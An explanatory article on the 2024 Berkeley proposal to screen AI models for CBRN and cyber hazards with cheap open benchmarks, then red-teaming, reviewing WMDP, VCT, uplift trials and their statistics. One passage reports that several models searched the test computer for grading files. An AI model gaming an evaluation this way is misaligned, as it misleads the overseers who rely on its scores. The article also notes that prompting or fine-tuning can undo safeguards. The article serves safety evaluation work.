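# "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often": Berkeley's 2024 framework for assessing dual-use hazards of AI foundation models

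## The problem and the proposed two-step test

*Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* is a May 2024 paper by Anthony Barrett, Krystal Jackson, Evan Murphy, Nada Madkour and Jessica Newman, researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. It discusses how to test whether an AI model could help someone prepare a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack, or a cyber attack. The authors propose that developers run a cheap test often while building a model, then run an expensive test on the versions that score high.

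This description of the paper is based on its abstract and two later publications from the same group: *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Raman, Madkour and colleagues, and *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (the "Berkeley Profile").

The paper deals with foundation models, which are large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Some of their abilities are dual-use capabilities, meaning that they have legitimate uses, such as in a laboratory or a software company, but could also help someone prepare an attack. Raman and colleagues cite a 2022 case involving a more specialized model. Urbina and colleagues made simple changes to a model for finding new drugs, and in less than six hours it generated computer designs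 for 40,000 toxic molecules. Some were new and predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents.

### The US government's definition

The paper appeared about half a year after President Biden signed an order that gave such models a name in US policy. Under *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as printed in the Federal Register, a "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model that:

- learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels);
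- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts;
- is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order lists three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. The third is outside the Berkeley paper's main concern.

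A model meets the definition even if its developer releases it with safeguards against dangerous use. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain the relevant knowledge, so an evaluator who records only the refusal has tested the safeguard and not the knowledge. Raman and colleagues argue that some risk thresholds should not take safeguards into account, because users can get around virtually all of them with carefully worded prompts or undo them with further training.

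The order's term is narrower than "foundation model" as most people in the field use it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that the common usage has no minimum number of parameters, and that not all foundation models show dual-use capabilities. The order's definition contains no test for identifying the ones that do, and no score at which performance counts as "high". The order left part of the work of identifying them to the Commerce Department, which was to produce guidelines for red-teaming. The department's standards institute, NIST, cites this mandate in its draft guidance on misuse.

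President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 introduced a successor to the 2023 definition, the "covered frontier model". The new order asks companies to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary government review before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unlike the 2023 definition, the new one uses a test to determine which models qualify. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold. The benchmark doesn't cover CBRN capability. The framework that followed in August is unpublished, but according to sources cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), it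 covers only closed-source models. If so, it excludes the models that outsiders can modify most easily, which the 2023 definition plainly included.

### Two kinds of test

An open benchmark is a fixed, public set of questions and answers that anyone can use to score a model cheaply. A program puts the questions to the model and counts the correct answers. Scores are comparable because every model gets the same questions, and a developer can rerun the benchmark whenever a model changes.

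The weakness of open benchmarks comes from publishing their questions and answers. Suppose that most attempts to produce a certain agent fail at one step, and that only a few specialists know why. A question about that step would be an excellent test of whether a model is dangerous, but publishing it with its answer would teach the step to everyone who downloads the benchmark. Open benchmarks therefore have to leave out such details and test related knowledge instead, on the assumption that a model strong in one is likely to be strong in the other. Raman and colleagues, who name WMDP as an example of an open benchmark, state flatly that benchmarks "lack accuracy". The 2024 abstract also raises the concern that developers might game the test by training a model on its questions.

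A closed red-team evaluation is private, interactive testing by domain experts who can use security-sensitive knowledge. A virologist or a penetration tester works with the model over many exchanges, follows up on vague replies, and judges whether the advice would work in practice. In the 2023 order, "red-teaming" covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, including discriminatory outputs. "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often" uses the term more narrowly, to mean measuring how much a model could contribute to an attack.

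Such testing is slow. The Berkeley Profile repeats a guideline from the AI company Anthropic that subject experts and language-model experts together need 100 hours or more with a model to understand its abilities in one domain. If chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards each count as a domain, testing one model version takes at least 500 hours, and testing twenty takes at least 10,000. Barrett and colleagues also warn that shallow red-teaming can produce false assurance, so cutting the hours is risky.

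Part of the expense comes from the sensitive content, whatever the format of the test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, gave an example in Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market.

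The classified benchmark of 2026 is a standard procedure for comparing models, like an open benchmark, but it can contain secrets, like a red team. The drawbacks are that independent researchers cannot run or check it and that developers see the results only when the government thinks it appropriate.

### The proposal in order

"Benchmark Early and Red Team Often" (2024) first proposes a study by one or more research groups with enough money and access. They would run a range of frontier models (the most capable of their time) and near-frontier models through both open benchmarks and closed red-team evaluations. They would then calculate how strongly the two sets of scores correlate, meaning how far the models that do well on one test also do well on the other.

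If the correlation is substantial, developers can run open benchmarks frequently during development to quickly estimate a model's dual-use potential, and order an in-depth red-team evaluation of any model that scores high. This is the two-step screening described in later sections. Despite the paper's title, developers would run the benchmarks more often than the red-team evaluations.

In 2024, "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often" hypothesized a substantial correlation between benchmark scores and red-team results, which the study was meant to test. If the correlation turned out weak, a low benchmark score would be no reason to skip red-teaming, and the saving would disappear. Raman and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the original, restated the recommendation in February 2025 but omitted the study meant to justify it. They described open benchmarks as a quick and cost-effective preliminary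 evaluation, to be followed by in-depth red-teaming if the score indicates high dual-use potential.

There are decent reasons to expect some correlation between benchmark scores and red-team results, since a model that knows no microbiology will fail the public questions and be of little use to a red team's virologist. But a high correlation can mislead. If a study includes many weak models that fail both tests and a few strong ones that pass both, the correlation will be high even if the benchmark ranks the strong models almost at random. Screening decisions concern the strong models, so the choice of frontier and near-frontier models for the study matters. For a developer, the useful figure is how many hazardous models fall below a given score, which a correlation coefficient does not measure.

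### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer produces 20 versions of a model in a year. Running the open benchmark costs $1,000 per version, and a closed red-team evaluation costs $100,000. Five of the 20 versions are hazardous, meaning that a red team would find them so. The benchmark gives scores from 0 to 100, and the developer sends every version at or above a cut-off to the red team.

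| Cut-off | Versions red-teamed | Hazardous versions found | Hazardous versions missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5 | 3 | 2 | $520,000 |
| 60 | 8 | 4 | 1 | $820,000 |
| 50 | 12 | 5 | 0 | $1,220,000 |
| None: red-team everything, no benchmark | 20 | 5 | 0 | $2,000,000 |

With the cut-off at 70, the developer spends about a quarter of the cost of red-teaming every version and misses two of the five hazardous ones. Lowering the cut-off to 60 adds $300,000 and catches one of those two. Lowering it to 50 adds another $400,000 and catches the other, but most of that money goes to evaluating harmless versions.

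Benchmarking the 20 versions costs $20,000 however many score above the cut-off, which is a small part of the bill. Almost all of the saving comes from not red-teaming the low-scoring versions, so two-step screening is worth most when few models score high. If all 20 versions scored above the cut-off, the developer would pay $2,020,000, slightly more than for red-teaming alone, and the benchmark would not have helped narrow down which versions to red-team.

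The right cut-off depends on how much harm a missed hazardous model could do. If a model could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, spending $400,000 to catch the last hazardous version is easy to defend. Raman and colleagues recommend that developers set risk thresholds with a margin of safety, because risk estimates are uncertain and testers may not bring out everything a model can do. The same reasoning favors a low benchmark cut-off, although they were writing about levels of risk rather than benchmark scores.

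### Why some low scorers need a red team too

A real developer could not fill in the column of missed versions. With a cut-off of 70, the red team examines five versions and finds three hazardous, but the other 15 get no further test. The developer's records would therefore list only three hazardous versions, all caught by the benchmark, and omit the two that the benchmark missed.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that a screening test is often cheap and harmless while the definitive test is costly or invasive, so patients who screen negative are less likely to get the definitive test. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, when doctors verify only positive results, they overestimate the screening test's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flags.

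*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical case. Doctors screen 500 patients for cancer by imaging, and 100 have abnormal findings. Biopsies of 75 of these patients confirm cancer in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal findings have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, imaging caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%.

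The sensitivity can be corrected if the patients who had biopsies are typical of their groups. Fifty out of 75 implies about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal findings, and 5 out of 40 implies 50 cases among the 400 normal ones. Imaging then caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. This estimate is fragile because each of the five known misses stands for ten patients. With three known misses the sensitivity would be 69%, and with seven it would be 49%. In the paper's simulations, as its title indicates, such corrections worked poorly when there were few false negatives.

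AI developers would have far smaller numbers. Suppose the developer in the example picks three of the 15 low-scoring versions at random and red-teams them, for another $300,000. The sample has only a 37% chance of including at least one of the two hazardous versions. To raise the chance to 80%, the developer would have to test eight, which brings the total to $1,320,000. A cut-off at 50 would cost less, but nobody could know it was low enough without testing some of the low-scoring versions. Several developers could pool their results and get a better estimate for the same money if their benchmarks and red-team methods match.

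Low-scoring models need the same red-team evaluation as high-scoring ones, rather than a short, superficial session, for the comparison to be meaningful. Medicine has a parallel. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of blocked lung arteries in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them received the definitive test, and doctors judged the other 74 by a different standard. If the substitute is a weaker test, it misses cases that the definitive test would have found, and the screening test looks better than it is.

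Red-teaming only high scorers would also make the measured correlation unreliable. Versions that all score between 70 and 100 differ little on the benchmark, so random variation in testing could hide a real relationship or suggest a false one. The study in the 2024 proposal avoids this because every model takes both tests. Its result would hold for those models but might not hold for later ones, because developers change their training methods from one generation to the next. A developer who relied on the result for later models would have to keep sending some randomly chosen low scorers to the red team to check whether it still held.

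## What open benchmarks can and cannot show

Two-step screening depends on the benchmark in its first step. An early public benchmark for dual-use capabilities is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Li, Pan and colleagues released it with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), two months before the Berkeley paper, and thanked Anthony Barrett, that paper's first author, for feedback.

### WMDP: questions close to the hazard

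WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. None of the questions cover radiological or nuclear weapons. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* offers a ready-to-run version with 3,668 questions. The preprint had 4,157, of which 2,225 were on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Writing the questions cost over $200,000, but running them costs little.

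Li and colleagues worked out how a language model might help with each stage of an attack. Academics and consultants then wrote questions on knowledge that precedes hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question for quality.

In a separate step, experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and the team dropped all of them. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers also helped check the benchmark against US export controls.

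According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Such a benchmark therefore suits the first step of two-step screening.

Li and colleagues also used the removed questions for a small test of the proxy. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private and gave them to two models before and after "unlearning", a procedure meant to strip out hazardous knowledge. Each time, accuracy on the private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones. This is encouraging, but it is only four data points. And because the private questions were also multiple-choice, the comparison doesn't show how much an expert could get out of the same models in a long conversation.

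### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Its original version has 322 questions, mostly about troubleshooting experiments, and some include images. It leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and none of the others.

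According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists with internet access scored only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The score is so low partly because test-takers get credit for a question only if they judge every statement in it correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get a seven-statement question right only 21% of the time. Someone who is right about 91% of the statements would get 52% of such questions right, so a moderate difference in knowledge can produce a large difference in scores.

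*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles approximate VCT scores for several models. The table adds scores from *Reasoning4Sciences*, SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Model | Release | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | about 30% | Anterola and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | *Reasoning4Sciences* |
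| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 35% | Anterola and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 41% | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 38% | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 42% | Anterola and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | SecureBio |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test. Scores rose unevenly, though, with o3 scoring higher than four later models. Differences in how evaluators ran the test may explain some of this unevenness.

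Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have reached similar levels. SecureBio released a revised VCT with 279 questions in July 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions without images. The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table because the questions differ.

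Refusals also distort scores. On a related SecureBio test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the score partly measures the safeguards. If the evaluator leaves them out, models are scored on different sets of questions. It is better to test a version without safeguards. The safeguarded GPT-5.6 Sol refused one multi-step biology task outright, while a variant that its developer had not trained to refuse set a new record on it.

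### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the models all score so high that it no longer separates them. Anterola and colleagues report that this has happened to a set of long-form questions about biological threats, which OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. By August 2025, GPT-5 had saturated all five parts of the set. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* finds that most public multiple-choice tests in this area have also become saturated. Models mostly scored below human experts on these tests in early 2023, and now clearly score above the experts.

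A benchmark can stop being useful for screening long before any model scores 100%. Suppose a developer red-teams every model that beats the experts. On the human-pathogen test, Reflection AI's 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, and the expert reference score is 31%, so the developer would have to red-team all 13. The top five were within one percentage point of each other, which is a single question on a 100-question test. Anterola and colleagues likewise conclude that expert-level performance on VCT cannot serve as a trigger for safeguards, because models already meet it. The developer could choose a higher cut-off, but it would be hard to justify because a score such as 55%, unlike the expert score, doesn't correspond to anything outside the test.

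The usual remedy is a harder benchmark. SecureBio's World-Class Biology has 96 open-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and the PhD biologists who took it averaged below 14%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, so a new benchmark may also soon become too easy. Scores on different benchmarks can't be compared directly, so a developer who wants to compare a new model with an old one has to run both on the new questions. Open answers are also harder to grade. Reflection AI used three language models as graders and marked an answer correct if at least two agreed that it was.

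### Questions that leak into training

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a better score. The Berkeley abstract raises this concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns that training on text that merely resembles the test can also inflate scores. It recommends checking that performance doesn't collapse when evaluators control for shortcuts, which are clues that let a model find the answer without the relevant knowledge.

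Private questions are a more direct check. A benchmark's designers can withhold a random share of the questions and compare a model's scores on the private and public parts. A model that does much better on the public part has probably seen those questions before. WMDP's 122 private questions are less suitable for this because the team removed them for being sensitive, so a model might do worse on them because they are harder.

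Secrecy also limits what outsiders can verify, so some designers withhold only part of a benchmark. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on multi-step biology tasks, leaves one sensitive prompt out of the publication.

Answers can also leak to agents, which can search the computer running the test. Reflection AI found that several models, including its own Beam, looked for files that might contain grading instructions or other information about the test. The models found nothing useful, but if the answer key had been on the computer, their scores would have been misleading.

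### Overlap with general ability

A high score on a dual-use benchmark might only reflect that a model is good at science in general. In the WMDP paper, an unlearning procedure cut Yi-34B's score on the benchmark's biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. This is some evidence that WMDP measures something that can change separately from general knowledge. But the procedure also sharply lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security sections. It could not separate hazardous knowledge from ordinary knowledge of the same field, and a benchmark score may not separate them either.

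A practical remedy is to run a general test alongside the dual-use one. In Reflection AI's results, Kimi K3 scored 59.3% on a test of everyday molecular biology and Beam scored 48.5%, a gap of over 20 questions. On the virology questions, Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3, 52% to 50.5%. A developer who ran only the general biology test would have underestimated Beam's relative strength in virology.

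### Knowledge without laboratory work

None of these question sets shows whether a person could carry out the physical work. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into stages and multiply the chances of success at each one:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing a stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. In an invented example, two stages depend on information and have a 50% chance each, and two are physical and have a 5% chance each. The overall chance is 1 in 1,600. If a model made both information stages certain to succeed, the overall chance would rise fourfold to 1 in 400, but most attempts would still fail at the physical stages. If a stage can be completed in several ways, a calculation based on only one of them underestimates the overall chance. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation is weakening some of the physical barriers.

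"Benchmark Early and Red Team Often" finds that most tests cover the early stages of an attack, while the later stages have no agreed tests for AI. A benchmark could therefore record a large gain in knowledge even though physical barriers keep the overall danger low, or miss a smaller gain at a stage that had been holding attackers back.

Benchmark developers have responded with tests of multi-step tasks. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's shift from asking whether models know biology to asking whether they expand harmful capabilities. SecureBio's newer tests have agents write code for a laboratory robot, use protein-design software, and rebuild published biological AI tools. In the rebuilding test, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average.

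Multi-step tests can rank models differently from knowledge tests. Beam narrowly came first of 13 models on the human-pathogen questions and tied for third on virology. On a computer-based DNA-design task from *ABC-Bench*, it came eleventh, passing 23 of 28 completed attempts. It solved each of the ten problems at least once, so its weakness was consistency. The task has only ten problems, and a design that passes the automatic checks might still fail in a laboratory.

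### A whole task in cyber

Cyber evaluators have an advantage here because cyber attacks take place in software. In "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network, an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack. Folkerts and colleagues published results from it in 2026. A program records how many steps the agent completes, so no expert has to judge whether its plan would have worked. Evaluators can run the same test on every model.

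Testing the whole sequence matters because models often do well on separate tasks but fail to chain them together or recover from their own errors, as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* points out. In the results that Anterola and colleagues compiled, Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 16 and GPT-5.5 completed 22. No model finished the full attack until April 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can be noticeably more capable, which supports Berkeley's advice to test often during development.

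The range narrows the gap between cheap and realistic testing because it is automatic, like a benchmark, but measures a complete task. It is still much more expensive than multiple-choice questions, since one attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues find no equivalent in biology.

A small token budget can make a model look weaker than it is. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger budgets substantially improve results in cybersecurity and several other fields, and that newer models usually achieve more at large budgets. It recommends reporting performance across a range of budgets. In screening, a low score on a small budget is therefore a weak reason to skip red teaming.

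The number of attempts also matters. Anterola and colleagues calculate that 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They propose stronger safeguards for any model whose success rate is distinguishable from zero at 100 million tokens, and they use the lower end of such an interval so that the decision does not depend on one lucky run. But with the method they chose, even one success puts the lower end above zero and would trigger the safeguards. Ten attempts can also miss a real capability, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten.

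The range also lacks some features of a real network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should include active defenders as well as passive, vulnerable systems. A model that can take over an undefended network might be caught when a security team is watching.

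## What red teams and human trials found, and whether benchmarks predict it

Experts who probe a model can show that it has a capability, such as giving sound advice on a difficult step in virology. But virologists know what to ask and can tell good answers from bad ones, so their success doesn't show how much the model would help a novice. It also doesn't show whether the novice could have found the same advice online.

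Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with a stated baseline, usually internet search. An uplift trial tries to measure it by comparing people who have access to the model with people who do not. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, make the same distinction. They value red teaming for "existence proofs of dangerous capabilities" but want a controlled comparison before anyone concludes that a model helps non-experts in general. In one of their examples, chatbots gave non-scientists dual-use biological information during a classroom exercise, but there was no control group, so nobody knows how the students would have done with a search engine.

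### The first controlled studies

In RAND's 2024 red-team study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 small teams plan a biological attack. They randomly assigned some teams to a control group that used only the internet, and the others to use a language model as well. According to Gupta and colleagues, the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time.

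This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because a study of 15 teams can reliably detect only a very large effect. If eight teams had a model and seven did not, the difference between the groups would have to be about one and a half times the typical spread between teams for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The models also dated from summer 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI ran a larger trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the trial found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant.

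### Novices on digital tasks

Later models produced a much clearer effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task in one of the two conditions. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

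Novices with models answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without, or roughly three and a half times as many. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the percentage of right answers.

On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with models also outscored experts on SecureBio's human-pathogen test (41.3% to 31.0%), but scored lower than experts on molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%).

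Models made no clear difference on one task, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On molecular biology, the models scored 49.2%, about twice the assisted novices' score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%, but this exception is doubtful because a few participants found the questions online. Because models often do better alone, a benchmark score can overstate how well a novice will do with a model, although an attacker with time to practice might close some of the gap.

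The trial scored people on benchmark questions. It therefore shows that a novice can obtain the knowledge that benchmarks measure, but not that the novice could plan or carry out an attack.

### Attack plans in four domains

Gupta and colleagues, working at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, came closer to the real concern by having 527 people with limited education in the relevant field write attack plans. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved attacks meant to cause 100 or more casualties, and the nuclear one involved smuggling material across a border. The model was unreleased.

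Each domain had three groups. A control group planned with a search engine, and a treatment group planned with the model from the start. A crossover group wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This allowed two comparisons:

- **Generative uplift** is the difference between plans written from scratch with the model and plans written from scratch without it.
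- **Revisionist uplift** is the difference between the crossover group's revised plans and its own first drafts.

The revisionist comparison included no group that revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could come from a second day's work.

Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. Amazon counted uplift as material only if at least one measure rose in both comparisons by at least a tenth of its scale, and the increases were statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. Experts separately judged whether the model's scientific instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD.

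| Domain | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological results are the most informative. Experts rated the model's instruction almost equally highly in both domains, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift, perhaps because participants in the chemical domain could find equally good information with a search engine. An expert who looked only at the model's answers could not have predicted this difference in uplift.

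The model may have had an effect even where the table has a "no". For example, revising with the model improved the operational side of the chemical plans, but the improvement did not meet Amazon's rule. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions, so a study with only one of them could have been misleading.

Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the radiological uplift and updated its content filters. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The scores are still forecasts, since nobody carried out the plans.

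### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block risky requests.

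The tasks simulated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used to carry genes into cells. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded.

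The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main result, the confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

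People with models did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of significance (P = 0.059). People with models also got further on average and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that access to models makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the range also includes no benefit.

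The participants' records suggest why the benefit was not larger. Models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often got sequences and materials wrong for DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, possibly because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. Participants who used models more weren't more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues also point out that novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language.

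There is some dispute about how much a lack of physical skill will continue to hold novices back. Anterola and colleagues cite Brent and McKelvey (2025), who found that models could guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. This shows that models can give such guidance, but it is compatible with the trial because most novices may fail to obtain or follow it. The trial is also dated, since it used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder.

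### Do benchmark scores predict uplift?

Uplift trials test the Berkeley hypothesis only indirectly, because their results also depend on the skill of the people using the model. Anterola and colleagues list trial results alongside VCT scores for several models, including three from Anthropic. The uplift figures compare the scores of protocols that people produced with and without the model.

| Model | VCT score | Uplift in Anthropic's trials |
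|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 35% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | No figure; slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |

Both measures rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, as the hypothesis predicts. The benchmark score rose again with Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

Three models are too few to show whether benchmarks predict uplift, because even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant. The first two models would show a perfect correlation in any case, since two points always lie on a straight line. The third, Opus 4.6, has no uplift figure, so the result depends on what "slightly less helpful" means. An uplift of 1.95 times would give a correlation of 0.75 across the three models, 1.90 times would give 0.46, and 1.80 times would give a slightly negative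 correlation.

The uplift figures are also uncertain because they come from small samples, and Anterola and colleagues found no confidence intervals for them. If each group's average score had a standard error of 10%, each uplift figure would have a standard error of about 14%, larger than the 8% gap between 1.82 and 1.97. Chance could easily have produced the rise, the later dip, or both. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which would distort the results further.

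The other models in the compilation provide little evidence on whether benchmarks predict uplift. The compilation pairs GPT-4o with RAND's finding of no significant uplift, but RAND tested models from a year earlier. For GPT-5, it lists expert red teaming instead of a trial. It describes GPT-5.5's biological uplift only as "modest", although that model has the highest VCT score in the compilation. Evaluators judged that none of the plans made with Mythos Preview was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, but that model has no VCT score.

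A proper test would need many more models. If a study of ten models found a correlation of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.13 to 0.92. Researchers would need about 29 models, all evaluated in the same way, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Red-teaming that many models would be expensive, and running a trial like Hong and colleagues' on each would cost far more.

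The digital and laboratory trials both used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Models with much the same benchmark scores gave novices a large advantage on written and coding problems but a small, uncertain one in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing the two estimates directly, because the participants, tasks and measures all differed. Still, a single score seems unlikely to predict uplift without reference to the task.

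This is a limited problem for two-step screening, because a model that scores high but gives little uplift costs the developer only money. The trials tested leading models, and Hong and colleagues chose theirs for benchmark performance, so the trials provide almost no evidence about models that score low but give a lot of help.

### Which baseline to use

Reflection AI compared its open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model, and had no internet-only group. Ten novices using Beam and ten using Kimi K3 had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the difference was not statistically significant. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would be about 1.1.

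Benchmarks would not have clearly predicted the trial's result, since each model led on some of the biology tests. Refusals could also have affected the trial. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 36%. If refusals explain Beam's lower score, we can infer little from it about how a copy modified to remove them would perform.

The reason to compare a new model with an existing one is to isolate what its release would change. Anyone who couldn't get Beam could download Kimi K3, so a comparison with internet search would attribute to Beam help that people can already get elsewhere and would still have if the release were blocked. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with an existing one can be valuable for judging the marginal risk of a release.

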